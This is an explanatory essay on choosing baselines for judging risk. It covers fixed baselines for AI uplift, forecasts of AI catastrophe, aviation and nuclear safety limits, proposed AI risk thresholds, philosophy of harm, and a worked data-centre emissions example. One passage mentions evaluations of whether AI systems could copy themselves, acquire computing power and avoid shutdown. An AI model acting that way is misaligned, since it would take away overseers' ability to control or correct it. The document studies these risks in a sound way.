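One way to stop the baseline from rising is to fix its date. If companies had to keep the risk no more than 50 percent above its starting level, the third model in the table would break the rule, at 73 percent above. Companies would have to choose the date in advance, because one that later moved it to just after the second model could release the third and fourth.

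The three companies already use fixed baselines for some of their danger thresholds. Anthropic's baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The companies could use the same baselines when they decide how much protection a model needs, and report the increase in risk since the last model alongside the increase since the fixed date.

An old baseline gets harder to test against over time. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI search summaries to create an internet-only group, and everyone in that group had already received four hours of training in using AI. By 2030 it may be difficult to find volunteers who haven't learned some of their biology from a chatbot. Comparing against a fixed date also doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes since then, such as cheaper laboratory equipment.

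A limit on total risk, like the ones regulators set for nuclear power stations, doesn't need a starting date. If the limit were 200 units, the fourth model would push the total over it, even though that model adds the same 20 percent as the others. Its developer could fairly complain that the first three had used up most of the allowance. A regulator could instead require all four developers to strengthen their safeguards until the total fell below 200. But it would first have to estimate the total, which is much harder than comparing two groups of novices.

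## Catastrophic AI risk compared with pandemics, nuclear power and aircraft

A regulator who wants to limit the risk of an AI catastrophe has to estimate how likely one is and decide how high a probability to tolerate. People use comparisons for both tasks, estimating the likelihood from what happened with earlier technologies or species and borrowing limits from industries such as aviation. A comparison can help with one task and be useless for the other. For example, we can learn something from the safety record of airliners about how much danger people will tolerate, but nothing about how often AI will cause disasters.

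### How far the estimates differ

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the risks from threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 89 were experts in AI and other relevant fields. They spent months making forecasts, arguing and revising. The table gives median estimates for 2100 from FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts in each row are specialists in that threat.

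| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

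In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. This gap is much wider than the tournament's because FRI chose people who strongly disagreed.

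Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire computing power and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

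The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. The groups therefore disagree partly about how soon AI could do such harm.

FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters, who had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but their forecasts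 of extinction could still be right.

Other surveys give different numbers, partly because their respondents differ. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, the mean was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such events are presumably more worried than most. AI experts also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many of them know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least worry least. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are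 more likely to learn them.

Surveys also define catastrophe differently, so comparing their results may mean comparing different events. FRI's tournament counted deaths, while the survey of AI researchers also counted the loss of human control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, set the threshold for catastrophic financial harm at $100 billion.

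The examples in a question can change the answer, as the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent. When it gave others examples of very unlikely events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The size of this gap suggests that few people had a firm view of the risk.

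### Which past cases count

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. Sceptics tended to start from how rarely species like ours die out and how often people have wrongly predicted disaster from new technology. Worried participants thought about what happens when a more capable species meets a less capable one.

The record of extinctions gives the lowest estimate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and at that rate humans have less than a 0.01 percent chance of dying out in the next 75 years. But the record shows only that natural causes such as asteroids, disease and changes in climate rarely kill off a species, which is weak evidence about a cause as new as AI.

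If we use past technologies to estimate the chance that a new one will end humanity, the result depends on how many we count. Suppose we list 100 important technologies, none of which has ended humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have never happened, puts the chance for the next one at 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. If we list 10,000 inventions, the chance is 0.01 percent. Nobody can say which list is right, and most items on either, such as zips, have little bearing on the risk from AI.

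The third class, in which a more capable species meets less capable ones, gives much higher estimates. Neanderthals and many large animals disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, but rats and pigeons have benefited from living near us. Competing species also evolved separately, while people build AI systems and can change them before release. These cases are better evidence that a less capable species can lose control of its future than for any particular probability.

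In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly, and they think this gives people time to deal with the dangers. A year earlier they had argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no similar events to count and no theory from which to calculate a probability. It is consistent for them to use a reference class for how fast AI will spread but not for whether it will kill everyone, because many technologies have spread through economies and historians can measure how long they took.

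*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could affect the world gradually at first and still differ from earlier technologies. This is correct, and it also applies to AI's early effects on jobs. But anyone who concludes that AI belongs to no useful class can't compare it with either Neanderthals or electricity. They have to argue from how AI systems work, and they can't treat the lack of precedent as evidence that the risk is high.

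### The 2023 statement and the plane

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement is about priority, and it neither gives a probability nor claims that AI is as dangerous as a pandemic. Governments already work hard to prevent a full nuclear war, which has never happened, so the comparison does count against the view that they should ignore a disaster because it has never happened. In FRI's tournament, both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which gives the statement some support.

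The evidence for catastrophic AI risk differs from the evidence for the dangers of pandemics and nuclear weapons. Pandemics have killed millions of people within living memory, and physicists know what a warhead does to a city. The signatures show that many well-informed people take the risk from AI seriously, but they don't provide comparable evidence of the risk itself.

The plane analogy is about how much risk to accept. In a New York Times essay in March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers believed there was a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board. They took the figure from a 2022 survey of over 700 AI researchers. Only about 160 of them answered the question whose median answer was 10 percent, and the median answer to a more general question about extinction was 5 percent.

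That correction barely affects the argument, because few people would board a plane with a 5 percent risk. Airliners have a fatal accident roughly once in several million flights. If the engineers' 5 percent were a thousand times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 20,000, still over a hundred times the usual risk. The analogy shows that people who believe anything close to these estimates can't call the risk normal.

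The aircraft analogy is little help in judging whether to believe AI researchers who predict a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers who predicted a crash would have test results and the records of similar planes, but AI researchers have nothing comparable. The analogy also assumes that refusing is easy, since a passenger can take another flight. A patient with a fatal illness might accept an operation with a 5 percent risk of death, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases may see AI the same way. Unlike the patient, though, most people have had no say over AI.

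### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation's best-known safety number dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working on standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains how they derived it:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, so system failures should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours.
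3. They found it impractical to check that all possible failures together met this limit, so they assumed that no more than 100 kinds of system failure could be catastrophic.
4. They gave each kind an equal share, which is one in a billion flight hours.

The aviation limit of one in a billion applies to a single kind of system failure. The limit for all system failures together was 100 times as high, so it is the better figure to compare with the total risk from AI. The one-in-a-billion limit also assumes 100 kinds of failure, and it would have been one in 10 billion if the assumption had been 1,000. The FAA says that its numbers aren't targets for the accident rate.

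Engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion per flight hour from the failure rates of a plane's parts, because nobody can test for it directly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need over 300 years to fly a billion hours. Suppose a plane has two hydraulic systems, can land with either, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But if one failure in every 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, the plane loses both about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the one-in-a-billion limit.

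The method therefore needs reliable failure rates and good evidence that failures are independent. The FAA expects manufacturers to justify both, for example from experience with similar equipment, and to add a margin of safety where they can't. As a rule, it also doesn't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

Even in aviation, regulators don't put a number on every risk. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests, because evacuations vary too much to estimate the odds. Many feared AI disasters involve people who misuse a model or fail to supervise it, so they are more like these cases than like a hydraulic failure.

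### Nuclear power's tenth of a percent

The 1986 US safety goals for nuclear power explicitly set limits relative to other risks. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restates them, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in other accidents, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of dying from cancer.

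At the time, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000. The limits were therefore 5 in 10 million a year for accident deaths and 2 in a million for cancer deaths. This kind of baseline can change for reasons unrelated to reactors. In 2022 accidents killed about 227,000 Americans, nearly 7 in 10,000, partly because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated its accident limit from that figure, reactors could be about a third more dangerous and still meet it.

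The 0.1 percent figure was a judgment about what counts as a small addition, and the goals have never been regulations. A new rule for advanced reactors allows companies to use the goals or propose other measures of overall risk. One public commenter wanted the goals in the rule, while another objected that nobody can verify very low accident frequencies from experience. The NRC (2026) replied in March 2026 that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough, and that it didn't intend to "establish reactor safety by comparison".

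To check a plant against the goals, engineers trace the sequences of failures that could release radiation, estimate how often each would happen, and calculate the doses people would receive. They can use decades of records from pumps, valves and power supplies. No one has an equivalent list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, let alone a failure rate for each.

### Proposed limits for AI

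*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies should set similar limits. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given size. Companies' published frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's "High" level for biology.

A risk threshold is defined in terms of the harm itself, so a regulator can use it to hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. A company that sets one in advance also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. However, the company can still produce a conveniently low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly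 on capabilities.

Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If ten people a year would attempt one, the model may add no more than one in a million to each attempt's chance of success. The company that develops the model has to work out which test results correspond to that limit. If 100 people a year would attempt an attack, the limit falls to one in ten million per attempt. Intelligence agencies probably know more than the company about how many people would try.

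The total risk a limit allows depends on its scope as well as its size. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company applied a limit meant for all its risks to each of ten categories separately, it would allow ten times as much risk in total. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the risk a model adds, which requires choosing a baseline.

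Most regulators seem to have taken their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, so a company copying an existing standard could choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

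Progress since 2024 has been slow. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 AI developers agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable levels of risk, but allows companies to define them by capability alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework at zero both for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk and for justifying departures from other industries' norms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted in September that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were still too vague to enforce consistently.

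*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, such as systems that decide which patients to treat first. No major jurisdiction has set them. Such rates would be easier to apply than a limit on extinction risk, because a hospital can test a triage system on thousands of past patients and count its mistakes.

### Applying a limit to a disputed estimate

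A regulator could try to apply existing limits to the forecasts anyway. The table converts four estimates into yearly risks, on the assumptions that each estimate is the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, that the risk stays the same every year for 75 years, and that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The second and fourth estimates come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

| Estimate | Chance by 2100 | Yearly risk of death, per million |
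|---|---|---|
| FRI's worried group | 20% | 3,000 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | 3% | 400 |
| FRI's sceptical group | 0.12% | 16 |
| A scenario associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | under 1.3 |

In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 100 in a million is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By this standard, AI development would be unacceptable under the first two estimates unless developers could make it much safer. Under the third, it could go ahead with every reasonable precaution, and under the last, it would need few or no precautions.

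The third row is the most surprising. FRI's sceptics think the worried group's estimate is more than 100 times too high, yet by the nuclear industry's standard the sceptics' own estimate is high enough to require serious spending on safety. Dismissing the risk altogether would require an estimate well below theirs.

Limits for accidents with many victims are stricter still. The sceptics' estimate of 16 in a million is above every acceptable level that Koessler and colleagues cite for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Under one common rule, the permitted chance falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. By that rule, a limit for eight billion deaths as strict as the one-in-a-million limit would be about one in 8 trillion a year. Neither AI developers nor anyone else whose work carries some remote risk of ending humanity could show that they met it.

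Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is about 1.5 percent. Both exceed the UK limit, but a regulator who relied on either would in effect let whoever picked the forecasters decide the policy.

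These limits also leave out the benefits of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what chance of disaster a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. It concludes that even a small chance justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases the planner would prefer not to develop the technology. This approach is better suited to a technology with large benefits, but it too needs a probability of disaster, as well as an estimate of growth and a judgment about how much future lives matter.

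A regulator who can't settle the probability could instead require specific safeguards, as the FAA does with evacuation equipment. For example, it could adapt the rule about single failures and require that no single broken safeguard let a model help somebody make a biological weapon. Testers could check this by switching off each safeguard in turn. They might miss a fault that disables several at once, as with the plane's hydraulics, but they could start before the sceptics and the worried group agreed on the risk by 2100.

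## How to tell whether a baseline is defensible

Comparisons help people understand unfamiliar numbers, as the US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) acknowledges. Some people still object to any comparison between AI's harms and other harms, because they expect it to be used to excuse AI's harms.

People also have limited time and attention. *AI and the Water Wasting Machine* (Boyd, 2026) quotes an estimate that making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million chatbot prompts. Someone who sends 200 prompts a day would need 74 years to use that much, so to save water, she should think about her clothes first.

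Judging fairness also requires comparisons. If a town charges a data centre for every litre and gives a brewery the same water for free, the data centre's owner has a legitimate complaint, even if the price is reasonable.

### Why a comparison can't settle what is acceptable

The main argument on the other side is that one harm doesn't excuse another. The manual for chemical-plant managers made this point about driving. In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls overlooking it the "sheer size fallacy". He argues that a comparison can guide a decision directly only if the two things are alternatives in that decision. A farmer considering a pesticide needs to compare its risk with that of using a different pesticide or none, rather than with the risk of lightning, which he can't choose instead.

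In a chapter called *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, the National Research Council's committee also rejected the argument that a risk is acceptable because driving is more dangerous. Fires killed about a tenth as many people as driving did, but a homeowner would be foolish to ignore a dangerous stove for that reason. She should take reasonable precautions against every hazard she can control.

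The committee concluded that a comparison alone cannot show whether a risk is acceptable, because the size of a risk is only one of the things that matter. It also doubted that better information would end most disputes. If some people get the benefits and others bear the risks, an accurate comparison may only make their disagreement clearer.

Sometimes the baseline is no better than the thing it is supposed to excuse. The philosopher Boyd imagines a machine called the Water Waster 3000, which uses drinking water every day to spin a wheel that isn't connected to anything. A few people enjoy watching it. The machine wastes water no matter how much other industries use, and a critic can consistently think that golf courses waste water too. The example shows that part of the dispute is about whether AI is worth the water, which nobody can settle by comparing litres. It doesn't show that AI wastes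 water, and Boyd doesn't claim that it does.

The people who bear a harm may also get little in return. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh its total harm to health. The neighbours bear all of the harm but receive only a small share of the benefits. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Except in exceptional cases, this right can be overridden only when the risk is in the person's own interest. Taken literally, the rule would let one resident block a new hospital because its ambulances would make her street more dangerous. It is easier to accept a weaker rule that anyone who weighs harms against benefits should show who gets each.

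### Whataboutism

Whataboutism is the tactic of answering criticism by pointing to similar misdeeds by others, most often the critic. In 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair plane to land and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia accused them of double standards, citing the Bolivian president's plane, which made an unplanned landing in Vienna in 2013 after false reports that Edward Snowden was on it.

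Whether such a reply is relevant depends on what the critic has claimed. Suppose the owner of a golf club campaigns against a data centre because it would use too much water, and the company replies that his club uses ten times as much. The reply is relevant if the council is deciding where to save water first. It is also relevant to whether he is consistent, because he needs to explain why his principle doesn't apply to his own lawns, and to whether he is sincere, since he may just want the water for himself. But if the aquifer can't supply the data centre, his objection holds even if he is a hypocrite, and his club's water use makes the shortage worse.

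Showing that a critic is inconsistent doesn't show which judgment the critic should change. The golf-club owner could stop objecting to the data centre or stop watering his fairways. *In Defense of Whataboutism* (Wright, 2022) describes Wright's outrage at both Russia's invasion of Ukraine and America's invasion of Iraq. He brings up Iraq without excusing Russia's invasion.

The behaviour of others can also affect what punishment is fair. At the Nuremberg trials, the lawyer for the German admiral Karl Dönitz showed that the US Navy had also sunk ships without warning. The judges still found that Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, but they didn't base his sentence on those violations.

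Boyd thinks people can criticise AI's water use without hypocrisy, just as someone who has recently bought jeans can criticise a neighbour for leaving a tap running. This is right if the critic has a reason to think chatbots are less worthwhile than jeans, which may be harder to argue if they already own ten pairs.

The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin, who summarise their work in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2024), tested how well whataboutism works on Americans. In 2021 they had 2,452 people read invented stories in which Russia, Turkey or Germany mistreated refugees or secretly funded a candidate in a French election. In each story the US government criticised the country and threatened to punish it. The country then made no comment, denied the charge, or pointed to something the United States had done, which independent fact-checkers confirmed. The table shows how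 support changed compared with no comment, in percentage points:

| American misdeed in the reply | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No significant change |

The replies worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, an American ally. In a second experiment, with 3,200 people, the US government responded to the replies. None of its responses helped in the election story. In the refugee story, approval recovered by 11 points when the government admitted fault and said it had made improvements, and by 8 points when it described its wider record of helping refugees.

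People gave more weight to similar, recent misdeeds, which is reasonable if they were judging the critic's sincerity. Chow and Levin's analysis supports this reading. Lost credibility accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval, and belief that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for about 5 percent, though such estimates rest on strong assumptions. The researchers asked about America's response, not whether mistreating refugees was wrong, so the results don't show that people excused the harm. Comparisons between AI and golf may also be less persuasive than these replies, because most critics of data centres don't own a golf course.

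### Worse than what?

Most philosophical accounts of harm say that the victim ends up worse off, but they too disagree about the baseline. In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg compared the victim's situation with what it would have been otherwise. Suppose kidnappers hold a woman until she misses the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before, since she had never had the money, but worse off than she would have been.

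Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise gives odd results when another harm was on its way. Suppose a careless taxi driver crashes and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. By this baseline, the driver saved the passenger's life. Feinberg replied that the driver did harm him during the time before the plane crashed, and should pay for the rest of the injury because only a fluke had made that time so short. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, objects that if we count everything that would have happened, the passenger was better off from the moment his leg broke.

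Perry also discusses a real case in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Whoever started one fire could truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway. AI companies can likewise argue that withdrawing a dangerous model would not prevent the harm if equivalent models are available.

Perry concludes that a person is harmed only if one of their interests becomes worse than it was before. The burned house and the broken leg clearly qualify, and Perry argues that the kidnapped woman also lost something she had, the opportunity to compete. A harder case is a child born with one arm because someone injured the mother before she conceived, since the child never had two arms to lose. Perry tentatively answers that the child lost a natural potential to grow two, but admits that this comes close to asking what would have happened otherwise.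 Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, also defends the "worse than before" baseline against such counterexamples.

In another of Feinberg's cases, a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but less than competent treatment would have. The patient is better off than he was before and than he would have been without treatment. If the doctor harmed him, it is because he is worse off than he was entitled to be.

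That third baseline also helps to separate harming someone from failing to do them a favour. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. The three baselines give these verdicts:

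| Case | Worse than before? | Worse than otherwise? | Worse than entitled to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapped contestant | No (Feinberg), yes (Perry) | Yes | Yes |
| Passenger with a broken leg | Yes | No | Yes |
| House reached by two fires | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negligent doctor's patient | No | No, compared with no treatment | Yes |
| Robin without golf clubs | No | Yes | No |

The last column probably matches most people's intuitions in every row, but only because it already includes a judgment about what people are owed. Beckers and colleagues make that judgment explicit by giving each case a default level of wellbeing, which an outcome must fall below to count as harm. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed if the default includes a tip, as it plausibly does in the United States but not in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will choose different defaults.

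Beckers and colleagues' method also deals with harms that would have happened anyway. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body, and the cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him.

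In one example, a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. The manufacturer compares his injury with the one he would have suffered in that crash. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both. The definition shows that they disagree about which alternatives existed, but not who is right.

Kamm (2003) argues in *Baselines and Compensation* that compensation should sometimes take account of harm that would have happened anyway. If a driver deliberately breaks a passenger's leg to keep him off a doomed plane, we should compare the injury with the plane crash. That comparison doesn't apply to a careless driver who knew nothing about the plane. By this reasoning, a company can't excuse a harmful product just because a rival would have sold one. It would need to show that its own product was an appropriate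 response to the rival's.

Another option is to stop saying that an act simply harms someone. According to Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross would let us say only that an act turns out worse for a person than one alternative and better than another. Eggleston disagrees, but Norcross's way of speaking suits public arguments about AI. A translator who earned $50,000 last year and $52,000 this year is better off than before. If she would have earned $60,000 without AI, she is worse off than she would have been. It is harder to say whether she is worse off than she is entitled to be. Few people think she has a right to keep customers who prefer a machine, but many think the company owes her something if it trained the machine on her translations.

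### Seven tests

These arguments suggest seven tests for a baseline:

1. It should fit the question. A council that must approve or reject a data centre needs to compare the town's future with and without it. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, similarly argues that only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. If readers just want to picture an amount, an unrelated baseline will do.
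2. Both sides should have the same system boundary and units, or the ratio will partly reflect what the analyst decided to count. The National Research Council's committee criticised a comparison of radon with car accidents for failing to specify the level of exposure to each. A mismatch does no damage if correcting it would only strengthen the conclusion.
3. The scale and place should match the people affected, because a national average can hide what happens to the neighbours. Carbon dioxide is an exception, since it warms the climate equally wherever it comes from.
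4. The comparison should show growth if the harm is growing, since today's figure may be out of date before a new building opens. This matters less for a project with a fixed size and end date.
5. Anyone who uses the comparison to justify a decision should consider benefits and alternatives. Even a small harm is hard to defend if it brings little benefit or would be cheap to prevent. A scientist who only measures the harm can leave this to whoever makes the decision.
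6. The conclusion should survive other reasonable baselines. Using several also protects readers who misjudge one of them. But if the law sets a limit, a company that exceeds it can't appeal to a more flattering baseline.
7. The speaker should accept the same comparison when it cuts the other way. Readers can't see which baselines he discarded, but they can ask whether he would let an opponent argue like this. A hypocrite's arithmetic may still be correct, so failing this test is a reason to check the comparison and not to reject it outright.

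### The tests applied to a power plant

Suppose an AI company wants to power a new data centre with its own gas turbines. The turbines would emit 150 tonnes a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs. In a leaflet, the company says this is only 5 percent of the 3,000 tonnes that the county's traffic emits.

The county board has to decide whether to permit the turbines. The traffic will be there either way, so the 5 percent figure gives residents a rough idea of how large the turbines' emissions are, but the board can't base its decision on it. The figure also leaves out the site's diesel generators, though their 30 tonnes would raise it only to 6 percent.

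Location makes a much bigger difference. About 4,000 people live within a kilometre of the site, and traffic there emits 60 tonnes a year. The site would emit three times as much. Tall chimneys might carry most of the gas away, so the board should ask for a forecast of what these residents would breathe.

The leaflet also covers only the first of four identical phases. By 2030 the whole site would emit 720 tonnes. If cleaner cars had cut traffic emissions to 2,400 tonnes by then, the site would emit 30 percent as much as traffic.

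The data centre would bring the county $10 million a year in tax, little of which would go to the people who live beside it. Filters that remove 90 percent of the turbines' emissions would cost the company $2 million a year for the first phase. They would cut that phase's total emissions, including those from the generators, from 180 tonnes to 45.

The company could also compare its emissions with those of a coal plant on the same site, which emitted 400 tonnes a year until it closed. By that baseline, the neighbours' air would be cleaner than it used to be. But the first phase would emit four times as much as it would with filters. The claim that the emissions are too small to matter therefore holds under some reasonable baselines but not others.

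The company also does badly on the last test. A year ago it opposed a cement works near its headquarters that would have emitted 2 percent as much as the county's traffic. The company's opponents have a similar problem. They claim on posters that the data centre will pollute as much as 30,000 cars, but they didn't object when a hospital installed boilers that pollute as much as 10,000. They could reply that a hospital is worth the pollution, but then they would also have to argue about what the data centre is worth.

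The board has a good case for requiring the filters, whether or not 5 percent is a lot. The filters would cost about $15,000 per tonne of emissions removed. If the county could cut traffic emissions for $5,000 per tonne by replacing old lorries, the company could fairly say that its $2 million would do more good if spent on that. Traffic would then be a relevant baseline, though the 4,000 people beside the turbines would still have reason to want the filters.
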